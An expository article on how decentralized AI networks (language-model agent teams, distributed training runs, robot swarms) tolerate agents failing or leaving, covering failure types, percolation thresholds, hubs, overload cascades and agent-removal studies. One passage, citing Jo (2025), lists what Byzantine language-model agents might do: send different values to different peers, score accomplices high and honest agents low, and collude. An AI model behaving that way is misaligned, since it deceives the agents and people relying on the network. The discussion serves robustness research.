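# Fault tolerance of decentralized AI networks when agents fail or leave

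## Decentralized AI networks and the ways their agents fail

A decentralized AI network is a group of AI agents or machines that work together without all depending on any one member. An agent is a member that computes or decides for itself. It may be a language model that can run software tools and act on the results, a machine doing its share of a training run, or a robot. Engineers build these networks to write software, train models on hardware spread among many owners, and direct robots too numerous to steer one at a time. Part of their appeal is the expectation that a network with no indispensable member should survive the loss of any member. Whether a network survives depends as much on how its members fail as on how many fail.

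### Three kinds of network

One kind of decentralized AI network consists of language-model agents that divide a task among themselves. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which sixteen copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. No agent directed the others. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file, called a lock, into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the later one to choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes into a common repository and removed the lock. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could compile a working Linux kernel.

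In the second case, the members are machines that train one model over the internet. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with ten billion parameters, this way, using machines on three continents. Each site trained a full copy of the model on its own share of the data for a while, then averaged its changes with those of the other sites. Sites joined and left during the run, which engineers call churn.

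Robot swarms are the oldest of the three. In *Programmable Self-Assembly in a Thousand-Robot Swarm* (2014), Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal had 1,024 small robots arrange themselves into shapes such as a star. Each robot could exchange infrared messages only with others a few body lengths away, and it worked out its own position from theirs. But the experimenters placed four special robots to mark the shape's starting point.

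### Centralized, decentralized and independent arrangements

A network's topology is the pattern of who can message whom. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the main arrangements of language-model agents by their topology. In an independent arrangement, the agents work alone and send their results to an aggregator, which joins them without comparing them. In a centralized one, an orchestrator assigns and collects the work, and the workers exchange messages only with it. In a decentralized one, every agent can message every other, and the group settles on an answer through rounds of debate. A hybrid has a central orchestrator and some links between workers. Sixteen workers under one orchestrator need 16 links, whereas 16 agents that all message each other need 120. A hub is an agent with far more links than most, such as an orchestrator.

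In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) expect centralized teams to send fewer messages and make fewer conflicting edits than decentralized ones, but to wait on their slowest agent because the orchestrator has fixed each agent's tasks. Agents that pick their own tasks can work around a slow one, but they send more messages and overwrite more of each other's work.

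A network's decentralization is better judged by whether it needs any one member to keep working than by its topology alone. Independent workers can do without each other, but nothing reaches the user if the aggregator stops. The robots in the swarm had links only to near neighbors, far fewer than in Kim and colleagues' all-to-all pattern, yet no robot relayed everyone's messages. By this test, decentralization is a matter of degree, and a network can depend on a single member in one respect but not in another.

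An AI network can be decentralized in four respects: communication (whose links carry the messages), computation (who does the work, including planning), supply (where the models, software, hardware and power come from) and control (who can admit, change or stop the agents). Carlini's agents had no orchestrator and ran in separate software containers, but they all used one company's model and merged their work into one repository, and one researcher wrote the instructions and tests. INTELLECT-1 used machines from many owners, but one company chose the model and the training software.

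Designs that researchers call decentralized often still depend on a central component. In *PANDA*, a design for a peer-to-peer network of language-model agents, Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026) cite two earlier systems, Symphony and Internet of Agents, that route communication through central hubs. Other systems depend on a single provider to establish each agent's identity and enforce the rules. Spreading that provider over several machines makes it harder to disable, but Laws and Nita-Rotaru still consider it logically centralized. In PANDA, existing members vouch for new ones by signing certificates, in a chain that starts from one or more founding members.

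A single organization can control a network even when the agents organize their own work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a "collaborative swarm" that has no central controller, though one organization configures and deploys every agent. Their follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), sorts networks by who governs them. Under singular governance, one organization can reach every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can reach all the agents. Open environments have no central authority.

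### Departure, silent error and Byzantine behavior

Reid and colleagues' 2025 report describes a hypothetical manufacturer that uses four agents to run its supply chain. One forecasts demand, and the others order materials, schedule the factory and arrange shipping. The forecasting agent can illustrate three kinds of failure.

An agent departs when its program crashes or an operator removes it, so no forecast arrives. One of Carlini's agents departed by accident when it ran a command that shut down the loop that kept it running.

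Other agents can detect a departure, although at first they can't tell a slow agent from a dead one. In PANDA, each agent periodically sends another a ping, a short message that calls for a reply. If none comes, it asks several other agents to try. If they also get no reply, the network marks the silent agent as dead after a timeout and notifies the rest. With reliable delivery, the expected detection time is T × e/(e − 1), or about 1.6T, where T is the interval between pings. A shorter interval speeds up detection but adds traffic. An agent removed by mistake announces itself again when it learns of its removal. Once the others have detected a real departure, one spare agent that can make forecasts is enough to replace the missing one.

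In Reid and colleagues' own scenario the forecasting agent keeps running and makes a mistake. It misreads a bar chart, taking 10.5K units for 105K, and the purchasing agent places rush orders for 105,000 units' worth of material. This is a silent error: wrong output, without intent to harm and without any signal that something is amiss. (The older literature can mislead here. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a reference work of 2004, use "silent failure" for a component that sends nothing, which is a departure. A wrong output that nobody flags is in their terms an unsignaled failure.)

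Silent errors are harder to tolerate because the usual checks don't detect them. An agent can deliver a wrong forecast on time and in the right format, and still answer every ping. Spare agents may not help if the network doesn't compare their answers. PANDA can give the same subtask to several agents and accept the first successful response, which covers crashes well but would let through a wrong forecast that arrived first and looked normal. If two forecasts disagree, there is an error, but a third is needed for a majority to decide which one is wrong. In general, a vote needs 2f + 1 agents for the correct ones to outnumber f mistaken ones.

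*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) adopts the 2f + 1 figure by treating language model errors as crash faults. This label is imprecise because a crashed agent sends nothing, while a mistaken one sends something wrong. Standard crash-tolerant protocols also use 2f + 1 members, but they do so because any two majorities then share a member, which prevents the group from settling on two conflicting decisions. A vote on answers uses 2f + 1 members so that right answers outnumber wrong ones.

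Suppose the forecasting agent sends 10,500 to the factory scheduler and 105,000 to the purchasing agent, and tells each that the other received the same figure. An agent that may behave in any way, including this one, is called Byzantine, after the Byzantine Generals Problem that Lamport and colleagues posed in 1982. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) lists what such an agent might do in a group that answers questions and scores the answers: reply with advertisements, fail to reply, score its accomplices high and honest agents low, send different values to different agents, or collude.

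If a Byzantine agent sends conflicting messages to two others, neither recipient can detect the conflict from its own message. They have to compare what they received, and either of them may also be Byzantine and misreport it. The classic result is that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f Byzantine ones. A Byzantine agent may do anything, including stop or make one consistent mistake, so a design that tolerates f Byzantine agents also tolerates f departures or f silent errors, but the reverse does not hold.

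The table gives the smallest group that can cope with f failures of each kind, and what that means for a group of sixteen.

| Failure | What the peers receive | Agents needed for f failures | Failures that 16 agents can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | Nothing | f + 1 | 15 |
| Silent error | The same wrong output | 2f + 1 | 7 |
| Byzantine behavior | Anything, possibly different for each peer | 3f + 1 | 5 |

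The top row assumes that any surviving agent can do the job and that a working recipient is available to receive the result. The middle row assumes that the vote counter is reliable and that correct answers match one another. Byzantine agreement can work with fewer members under stronger assumptions. Jo requires only an honest majority among the agents that answer and among those that score, but it also requires that agents sign their messages and that no message takes longer than a known limit.

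The line between mistaken and Byzantine agents is partly a choice. Jo counts an agent as honest if it follows the protocol, even when its answers are poor, while *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) sorts agents into reliable, faulty and adversarial groups. A Byzantine failure doesn't have to be malicious. Avižienis and colleagues apply the term to any failure that different users perceive differently, which a damaged component can produce. They warn against automatically designing for the worst from every agent, because the extra agents and more complicated protocol can make the system less dependable overall.

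### What fault tolerance means

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is an incorrect part of the system's state, and a failure occurs when the service the user receives is no longer correct. A failure at one level of a system is a fault at the next. When the forecasting agent fails, the supply-chain network has a fault, but the network fails only if the company ends up with the wrong order. Fault tolerance is the ability to avoid service failures while faults are present.

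In the same vocabulary, robustness is a narrower term that means dependability despite faults from outside the system, such as a corrupted sales report. Avižienis and colleagues list resilience only as a synonym for fault tolerance, though in ordinary use it covers both withstanding damage and recovering from it.

Graceful degradation means that function falls roughly in proportion to the number of agents lost, without a sudden collapse. While Carlini's sixteen agents were each fixing a different failing test, losing four should have slowed the work by about a quarter. When they turned to the Linux kernel, all sixteen ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Most of them added nothing, so losing them would have made little difference until Carlini found a way to split the job. A fault-tolerant network can still degrade badly. If spare agents cover every loss without alerting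 anyone, service continues unaffected until the last spare is gone and then stops. Avižienis and colleagues note this danger and recommend that systems that hide faults also detect them.

A claim that a network is fault-tolerant is therefore meaningful only if it specifies what the network must keep doing, which kind of fault it faces, and how many faults occur at once. Laws and Nita-Rotaru's main result is that PANDA completes 100% of its tasks under faults that stop other systems. The tasks are questions from the HotPotQA benchmark, and the faults are ones PANDA can detect, such as crashes, broken links and malformed replies. A subtask sent to n agents survives n − 1 failures before the team has to recruit another agent. A completed task can still have a wrong answer, and Laws and Nita-Rotaru report accuracy separately. Judged by completion alone, the forecast of 105,000 units would be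 a success. Such precision seems rare. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) criticizes evaluations of multi-agent systems for almost always reporting average accuracy and paying far less attention to how the systems fail.

### The argument for resilience

Researchers who favor decentralized networks usually argue for them in a sentence or two. Laws and Nita-Rotaru adopt a peer-to-peer design to "eliminate single points of failure", meaning parts whose loss brings down the whole. Jo presents groups of language-model agents as a remedy for the single point of failure in a lone model, and then removes the group's leader because an attacker could target it. Mieczkowski and colleagues draw a parallel with how engineers combined many machines for capacity and robustness earlier in the history of computing. They name the means as redundancy (having more agents able to do a job than the job needs),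 replication and consensus.

None of them lays out every step. Put together and made explicit, the argument rests on five premises:

1. When agents fail or leave, the survivors stay connected, so that messages can still reach every agent that needs them.
2. The survivors can do the lost agent's work. They have the skills, the information and the spare capacity.
3. A fault stays where it began, and the other agents do not take over its effects and pass them on.
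4. The other agents recognize a bad agent and exclude it, or they outvote it.
5. Agents fail independently, so that one failure does not make another more likely.

For departures, the first two premises matter most. Silent errors and Byzantine behavior also involve the third and fourth, because the faulty agent stays in the network and keeps sending messages. The fifth determines how much safety a given number of agents provides. Suppose each of three agents has a one-in-ten chance of crashing during a task. If the crashes are independent, all three crash with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If each agent instead has a one-in-ten chance of giving a wrong answer, a majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Neither calculation holds if the agents share a cause of failure, such as one power supply or one underlying model.

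## Whether the remaining agents stay connected

The argument for resilience starts from the premise that the survivors can still exchange messages. That depends on the topology and on which agents fail. An agent's degree is the number of other agents it can message directly. A connected component is a group of agents that can all reach one another, directly or through other members, and that has no links to anyone outside it. When an agent fails, its links go with it, and the premise holds if the survivors still form a single component. Vertex connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose loss can split the rest. (If every agent has a link to every other, no loss can split them, and by convention the vertex connectivity is one less than the number of agents.)

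### Ten agents

In a star, nine agents are each linked only to the tenth, the hub, as workers are to the orchestrator in Kim and colleagues' centralized arrangement. In a ring, each agent is linked to two neighbors. In a complete graph, all ten can message each other, as in Kim and colleagues' decentralized arrangement. The table compares these layouts and a star whose outer agents also form a ring.

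| Layout | Links | Vertex connectivity | Chance that survivors stay connected after one random loss | The same after three random losses | Largest component after the worst three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 9 | 1 | 90% | 70% | 1 agent |
| Ring | 10 | 2 | 100% | 8% | 3 agents |
| Star with outer ring | 18 | 3 | 100% | 78% | 4 agents |
| Complete graph | 45 | 9 | 100% | 100% | 7 agents |

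The ring stays connected after any single loss, while the star splits into nine isolated agents if the hub fails. After three random losses, however, the star is more likely to stay connected. It splits only if the hub is among the lost agents, which happens 30% of the time. The ring stays connected only if the three lost agents were adjacent, which is true of 10 of the 120 possible combinations. Vertex connectivity is therefore a poor guide to the typical case, although it describes the worst case well.

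Barabási makes a similar point in his textbook *Network Science*. In a star of N agents, a single random failure hits the hub with probability 1/N, so a larger star is safer against one accident but no safer against an attacker who knows where the hub is. Linking the outer agents to each other removes the dependence on the hub but doubles the number of links. A complete graph, in which every agent is linked to every other, stays connected no matter which agents fail. However, it needs 45 links for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand, so large networks usually have to use far fewer.

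### Percolation in large networks

In a sparse network of thousands of agents, a few failures will nearly always disconnect at least one remaining agent, if only because its one neighbor has failed. Network theorists therefore use a weaker standard than full connection, which is whether a giant component survives. A giant component is a connected group that holds a substantial share of the agents, however large the network is.

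Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, explains when the remaining agents stay connected. Barabási introduces it with pebbles dropped at random on the intersections of a grid, where neighboring pebbles form clusters. The clusters stay small until the pebbles reach a certain density, just above which one cluster spans the grid. Removing agents from a network reverses this process. The giant component, which is the largest connected group of agents, shrinks slowly at first and then breaks into small pieces near a critical fraction of losses.

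Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived the critical fraction for networks in which the links are random apart from each agent's degree. Their condition can be understood by following a message. When it reaches an agent along one link, that agent needs another link to pass it on. A link is more likely to lead to an agent with many links than to one with few, because well-connected agents sit at the ends of more links. The average degree of an agent reached in this way is therefore higher than the ordinary mean. It is

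κ = (mean squared degree) / (mean degree).

One of those links is the one the message came in on, which leaves κ − 1 onward links on average. If a fraction f of the agents fails at random, each onward link still leads to a working agent with probability 1 − f. The giant component survives as long as (κ − 1)(1 − f) is greater than 1, so it vanishes when f reaches

1 − 1/(κ − 1).

In a random graph, every pair of agents has the same chance of a link. If the mean degree is z, the mean squared degree is z² + z, a standard result that appears in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks* (2009). Dividing by z gives κ = z + 1, so the threshold simplifies to 1 − 1/z. With a mean degree of 4, the mean squared degree is 16 + 4 = 20, κ is 20/4 = 5, and the network breaks up once it loses 75% of its agents.

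That figure overstates the network's fault tolerance, because many survivors lose contact well before the threshold. Random removal turns a random graph into a smaller one with a lower mean degree. When half the agents have gone, the mean degree is 2 and the giant component holds about 80% of the survivors. At 70% removal, it holds only 31%. A network that needs 95% of its survivors to stay in contact would fail after losing about 21% of its agents. The review *Network resilience* (2020) describes another measure, which accounts for this earlier damage by adding up the size of the largest component over the whole course of the removals.

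The formula also assumes that short loops are rare, so an agent's neighbors are seldom each other's neighbors. This assumption fits poorly for a robot swarm with short-range messages, where robots near the same robot are usually near each other. Such a swarm is closer to Barabási's grid, which has its own threshold. The formula is also unsuitable for a team of ten or sixteen agents, where one can count the cases instead.

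### Random losses and the removal of hubs

Hubs raise κ steeply because it depends on the square of the degree. They therefore make a network more tolerant of random losses, most of which hit agents with few links. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási tested non-random losses on two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, for a mean degree of 4. One was a random graph. The other was scale-free, meaning that the share of nodes with k links falls off as a power of k, slowly enough to leave a few nodes with very many links. They grew it by adding nodes that were more likely to link to well-connected ones.

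Albert and colleagues measured the average shortest path between nodes. In the scale-free network, randomly removing 5% of the nodes left it unchanged, while removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. In the random graph, removing the best-connected nodes instead of random ones made little difference to path length. Under random losses, nodes broke off from the scale-free network one by one, and a large cluster stayed connected even at very high loss rates. When the researchers removed the hubs first, the network broke up after losing about 18% of its nodes.

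"Error and attack tolerance of complex networks" reports the same contrast in real networks. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, each standing for a separately run network, removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average path length, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The map split into disconnected pieces once about 3% of its nodes had been removed, starting with the best-connected. A sample of 325,729 web pages split when 6.7% were removed in the same way.

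They report that the random graph breaks up after losing about 28% of its nodes, but the formula gives 75% for random losses. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review by Albert and Barabási, uses the formula and repeats the comparison but omits the 28% figure. If the most connected nodes are removed first, the same condition on onward links gives a threshold of about 36% for this graph. On that calculation, even a network without large hubs tolerates only about half as much targeted loss as random loss.

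Estimates of how many random failures the internet can withstand before it breaks apart vary with what researchers assume about its largest hubs. Cohen and colleagues assumed a network of more than a million nodes, with connections per node following a power law, and concluded that over 99% of nodes would have to fail. Barabási gets 97% from the measured number of connections at each of 192,244 routers, the machines that forward internet traffic. *Network robustness and fragility* models an internet-like network that has a limit on the size of hubs and survives the loss of more than 80% of its nodes. Independent accidents could not plausibly cause losses anywhere near this large.

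Thresholds for targeted removal are much lower, though they vary widely. In Barabási's estimates for ten real networks, a network of email contacts breaks up after losing 92% of its nodes at random, but only 4% when the removal is targeted. For a power grid the figures are 61% and 20%, and for a network of citations between papers they are 96% and 76%. A network can also become hard to use before it breaks up. Cohen, Erez and colleagues conclude in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* that the disruption from an attack matters even below the critical threshold.

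Researchers have since disputed how common scale-free networks are. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), Broido and Clauset examined nearly 1,000 real networks and found no evidence of a scale-free pattern in 43% of them and only indirect evidence in many others. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that statistical tests can wrongly reject a power law in networks of limited size, and finds that many networks pass once the analysis accounts for their size. It cites Voitalov and colleagues, who require a power law only among the better-connected nodes and find such networks far from rare.

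The dispute over scale-free networks matters less for fault tolerance than it might seem. The threshold for random loss depends only on the mean degree and the mean squared degree, whether or not the degrees follow a power law. A star network, for example, is not scale-free in any useful sense, yet losing its hub disconnects all the remaining agents from each other.

### Hubs among AI agents

Networks can acquire hubs that nobody planned. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge give the example of Gnutella, a file-sharing network without a central server. Its largest component had 574 nodes. Randomly removing 20% of the network left 427 nodes in the largest component, while removing the 22 best-connected nodes, or 2.8% of the total, left 301.

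Something similar has happened on Moltbook, a social network for language-model agents that opened in January 2026. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million comments from the site, with 39,924 agents in their data. They drew a link from one agent to another if the first had commented on the second's posts. The median agent had received comments from 6 others, and the most popular from 1,031. A densely linked core of 343 agents made up 0.9% of the network.

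Sodano and colleagues then removed agents at random, by how many others had commented on them, or by how many they had commented on. The table shows the largest component's size as a share of its original size.

| Agents removed | Random | Most commented-on first | Widest-ranging commenters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

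After a random loss of 20% of the agents, the largest connected component still held 78% of the original network, which was nearly all of the roughly 80% that remained. Removing the 1% of agents that had commented on the most others, about 400 agents, cut off almost a quarter of the network. These commenters probably matter so much because most agents hardly comment, so a comment from one of them may be a quiet agent's only link to the others. The median agent had written one comment, while the most active had written more than 120,000.

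*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also found that a small group of agents started an exceptionally large number of interactions, and that highly connected agents tended to interact with poorly connected ones. The network's giant component was about as large as the degrees alone would predict, which gives some support for reasoning from degrees here. In a much smaller sample, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a mean degree of 4.16, almost the same as in the random graph that breaks up at 75%. But the threshold can't be calculated from the mean alone, because a network with the same mean and a few large hubs would tolerate more random loss and less targeted loss.

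The links on Moltbook are comments, and an agent without them can keep posting, so these results don't test agents that work together. Sodano and colleagues also ignored the direction of links when they removed agents. With direction ignored, 99.9% of the agents belonged to one component at the start, but only 33.5% could reach one another in both directions by following comments from author to recipient. The smaller figure is more relevant to a working team that needs replies. All the comments also pass through one website, whose failure would cut every link at once. Moltbook does show that agents free to interact with anyone can still end up depending on a few agents for contact.

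### Taking a network apart on purpose

The same results can guide someone who wants to halt a harmful network. If the network has hubs, removing the agents that hold it together works better than removing agents at random. Albert and colleagues saw a use for this in medicine, where a drug might disable the proteins on which a bacterium's internal network depends. A network without obvious hubs calls for a different approach. In 2014, the FBI and police agencies in other countries disrupted Gameover Zeus, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers. Its members passed information from peer to peer, so seizing any one server would not have stopped it. Investigators instead left the infected computers running and attacked the links between them, feeding them false peer addresses that redirected them to servers the investigators controlled. Either method needs a reasonably current map of the network,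 and members that can rejoin or find new peers may undo the work.

### Connected but overloaded

A path between two agents is of little use if the agents along it can't handle the traffic. In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), Motter and Lai showed how the loss of one node can bring down many others that were still connected. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path. A node's load is the number of these paths that run through it, and its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load, where α is its spare capacity as a fraction of that load. When a node fails, the traffic takes new routes. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

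Motter and Lai removed a single node from scale-free networks of about 5,000. Removing a randomly chosen node usually had little effect. With 20% spare capacity, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even with 100% spare capacity, the largest component lost more than a fifth of its nodes. In a network where every node had exactly three links and traffic was evenly spread, 5% spare capacity was enough to prevent a cascade.

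A node can be critical without having many links. In a model of the power grid of the western United States, where most nodes have similar numbers of links, removing the best-connected nodes did not start a large cascade of failures. But removing a single node with a high load reduced the largest connected component to less than half its size, even when every node had twice the capacity it normally needed. An agent that relays all the messages between two groups could be just as critical with only two links.

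Real power grids fail in this way. In August 2003, as Barabási recounts, a software bug disabled an alarm in an Ohio control room, and the operators did not redistribute the power after an overloaded line touched a tree. The failure spread to more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants and left about 55 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. When many nodes fail at the same time, a small difference in the size of the initial loss can determine how much of the network survives. *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) simulated such losses in Motter and Lai's model and found that most nodes survived when the initial loss was below a threshold, but the network disintegrated when it was above it.

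A team of agents can become overloaded while it is still connected. Suppose ten agents, all able to message each other, divide their work evenly and each run at 80% of capacity. If two fail, the other eight take over their share and run at 100%. If a third fails, seven agents have to do eight agents' worth of work, or 114% of capacity each, so all seven are overloaded at once. The team's vertex connectivity is 9, but it can lose only two members without overloading the rest. At 50% load, it could lose five. In general, n agents that each run at a fraction u of capacity and share work evenly can lose up to n(1 − u) members before the rest are overloaded.

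After the third loss, the outcome depends on how the agents respond to overload. If each stops when its load exceeds its capacity, as in Motter and Lai's model, the whole team fails. If they reject the excess, they degrade gracefully and can still do seven-eighths of the work. Language-model agents may instead let tasks queue, which delays their answers. Delays can be dangerous in a network that uses timeouts to detect departures, as PANDA does. The network may remove an overloaded agent by mistake and hand its tasks to the others, which increases their load further.

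## Whether the remaining agents can do the missing agent's work

Each of the ten agents in the overload example could do any other's work, so the team failed only because it lacked capacity. Many groups of language-model agents are less flexible, because their designers give each agent its own instructions and tools. When one of these agents leaves, the others may be unable to finish the job even if they are still connected and have spare capacity.

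### Spare copies and specialists

Two agents are spare copies if either can fill the same role alone. A specialist fills a role that no other agent in the group can take over. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an office team with both in *Agents That Matter*. Two of its five agents had the same tools, for customer records and email. The other three handled the calendar, project management and website statistics, and each was the only one with the tools for its job. The team can still email customers if one of the first two agents leaves, but it can't book meetings if the calendar agent does.

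All five agents ran on the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the email agents could presumably have managed a calendar if they had been allowed to. The calendar agent was irreplaceable because of a decision about permissions, which a designer can change.

A group needs fewer spare agents if each spare can fill any role. Suppose a group has four roles and needs all of them filled. With one dedicated spare for each role, it has eight agents but is certain to survive only one loss, because a second loss could leave the same role empty. With one agent per role and a single generalist that can fill any of them, the group has the same guarantee with five agents. In general, s generalists cover any s losses, provided that they have the tools and instructions for every role.

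Groups also depend on some specialists more than on others. In *PublicAgent*, Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) built a chain of four agents that answers questions from public data. One agent clarifies the question, the next finds a dataset, another analyzes it and the last writes a report. They tested the chain without each agent in turn, using 50 questions and five language models. Removing the agent that finds the data or the one that analyzes it caused between 243 and 280 catastrophic failures. Removing either of the other two made the reports worse. The remaining agents can still search for data with a vaguely worded question, but they can't analyze a dataset that hasn't been found.

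### Measuring how much a group depends on an agent

The simplest measure is leave-one-out removal. Run the whole group, run it again without one agent, and compare the success rates. If N is the whole group and v(S) is the success rate of a group S, the loss from removing agent i is

v(N) − v(N without i).

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players, takes account of smaller groups as well. Imagine that the agents leave one at a time, in random order, until nobody remains. An agent's Shapley value is the average fall in the success rate at the moment it leaves:

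φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of agents, |S| is the number of agents in S, and the sum runs over every group S that excludes agent i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S remain after i has left.

In a hypothetical group of three agents, A and B can both search for information, but only C can write the answer. The group succeeds whenever it has C and at least one searcher, and fails otherwise. The agents can leave in six possible orders.

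| Order of departure | Agent whose departure stops the group |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| B, A, C | A |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | C |
| C, B, A | C |

C's Shapley value is therefore 4/6, and A and B have 1/6 each. Leave-one-out removal gives 1 for C and 0 for each searcher. It correctly predicts the effect of a single departure, but it gives the searchers no credit even though losing both would stop the group.

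The Shapley value can mislead in the other direction by understating the effect of losing an indispensable agent. The agents' values add up to the full group's success rate (less whatever it would achieve with no agents), so indispensable agents have to share that total. If a group of two succeeds only when both members are present, each has a Shapley value of 0.5, but losing either one reduces the success rate from 1 to 0. Shapley values also take a lot of computation because they require testing every possible subgroup. For five agents, that means 31 groups, compared with six for leave-one-out removal.

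### Removing agents from working teams

Lu and colleagues applied both measures to teams on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The tasks were crafting items in a game modeled on Minecraft (PlanCraft), doing office work (WorkBench), answering research questions from a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus), and solving problems from programming competitions (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five workers in one of Kim and colleagues' four arrangements, and centralized and hybrid teams also had an orchestrator. To measure the effect of missing agents, the researchers ran 100 tasks from each benchmark three times with every possible subgroup of the team, with the other agents removed.

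By Shapley value, removing an agent lowered success in 91% of the 80 combinations of agent, benchmark and arrangement, and never raised it by more than 1.7 percentage points. Most of the effects were small, with a median size of 2.6 points, and a few agents accounted for the large losses. The orchestrator had the highest Shapley value in every centralized and hybrid team, between 0.16 and 0.34. On LiveCodeBench, the agent that wrote the code had a value of 0.62 in the independent arrangement and 0.64 in the decentralized one.

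The coding agent's teammates could read the program, and one of them could run it, but only the coding agent could change it. Teams without the coding agent solved no problems, while full teams solved about 64% of a separate set. The decentralized team also solved none without it, even though the remaining agents could all still message each other.

The orchestrators' Shapley values probably understate how much a team's performance would drop if its orchestrator left. If a coding team solves 64% of its problems but needs both its orchestrator and its coding agent to solve any, each has a Shapley value of only 0.32, even though losing either would reduce the team's score to zero.

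Lu and colleagues also measured how evenly the losses fell across each team. They divided the size of each agent's Shapley value by the team's total, which gives shares p₁ to pₙ, and calculated the normalized entropy:

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n.

The result is 1 if all the shares are equal and 0 if one agent has everything.

| Benchmark | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
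|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| WorkBench | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

On PlanCraft, WorkBench and BrowseComp-Plus, the losses were more even in teams without an orchestrator. On LiveCodeBench, they were more even in teams with one. Without an orchestrator, nearly all the loss there falls on the coding agent, and adding one creates a second indispensable agent to share it. If two agents in a team of five had equal shares and the others had none, the entropy would be log 2 / log 5, or 0.43, which is close to the measured 0.48. The team looks more balanced by this measure but is more fragile, because a random departure now removes an indispensable agent two times in five, up from one in four.

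Entropy is therefore a poor measure of fault tolerance on its own. It doesn't measure the size of the losses, so the independent team on BrowseComp-Plus scores 0.95 even though it answered only 4% of the questions with every agent present. A chain of specialists who are all indispensable would score 1, the maximum. The group of two searchers and a writer scores 0.79, though it fails without the writer.

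### Imagined absences and replacement models

To avoid so many reruns, some researchers have a language model read the record of what the full team did, ignore the missing agent's messages, and judge whether the others would have succeeded. Lu and colleagues compared these judgments with real removals. On PlanCraft, the two disagreed in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the judge predicted success where the reduced team failed. In centralized teams, the judges' estimated success rates were less accurate than guessing the average every time, although the judges ranked the subgroups in roughly the right order. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and none of the usual ways to improve a judge helped consistently.

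A likely reason is that the record comes from a run in which the missing agent took part, so the others' messages already contain what they learned from it. A judge can't easily discount that. The results on LiveCodeBench fit this explanation. When the agents worked independently, the judges mostly recognized that a group without its coding agent would fail, but they rated such groups much higher when the agents had exchanged messages. An operator who reads the logs to decide which agents the team could spare may make the same mistake.

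Lu and colleagues also tried replacing an agent's language model with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, while keeping the agent's role, instructions, tools and links. The median effect on success was 1.2 percentage points, less than half that of removing the agent, and 46% of the replacements improved success. Replacing the orchestrator's model changed success by between −4 and +3 points. The teams evidently needed an orchestrator, but GPT-OSS-120B could do the job about as well as GPT-5.4. Replacing the coding agent's model, however, lowered success in all four arrangements.

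The substitute still has to be capable enough to do the missing agent's work. In another test on PlanCraft, Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent. Larger models were not always better substitutes. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters performed about equally well in most cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did better than all of them when it replaced three agents.

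### When a smaller team does better

Pruning removes agents or links on purpose to save tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. It sometimes improves the results too, which seems to contradict these losses. *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave every link in a team a weight and adjusted the weights on 40 sample tasks to favor the links that helped. It then dropped the agents with the weakest links in each round of discussion, and afterwards pruned the weakest remaining links. An agent dropped from one round could return in the next, so this is milder than a departure.

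With Llama 3 8B, the smallest of three models that Wang and colleagues tested, AgentDropout raised the team's average score on six benchmarks from 65.7% to 68.7% and cut the tokens in its prompts by about 30%. Even at a dropout rate of 80%, the team scored 66.0%. But a single agent that reasoned step by step scored 65.6%, almost the same as the full team, so there was little performance to lose by removing agents.

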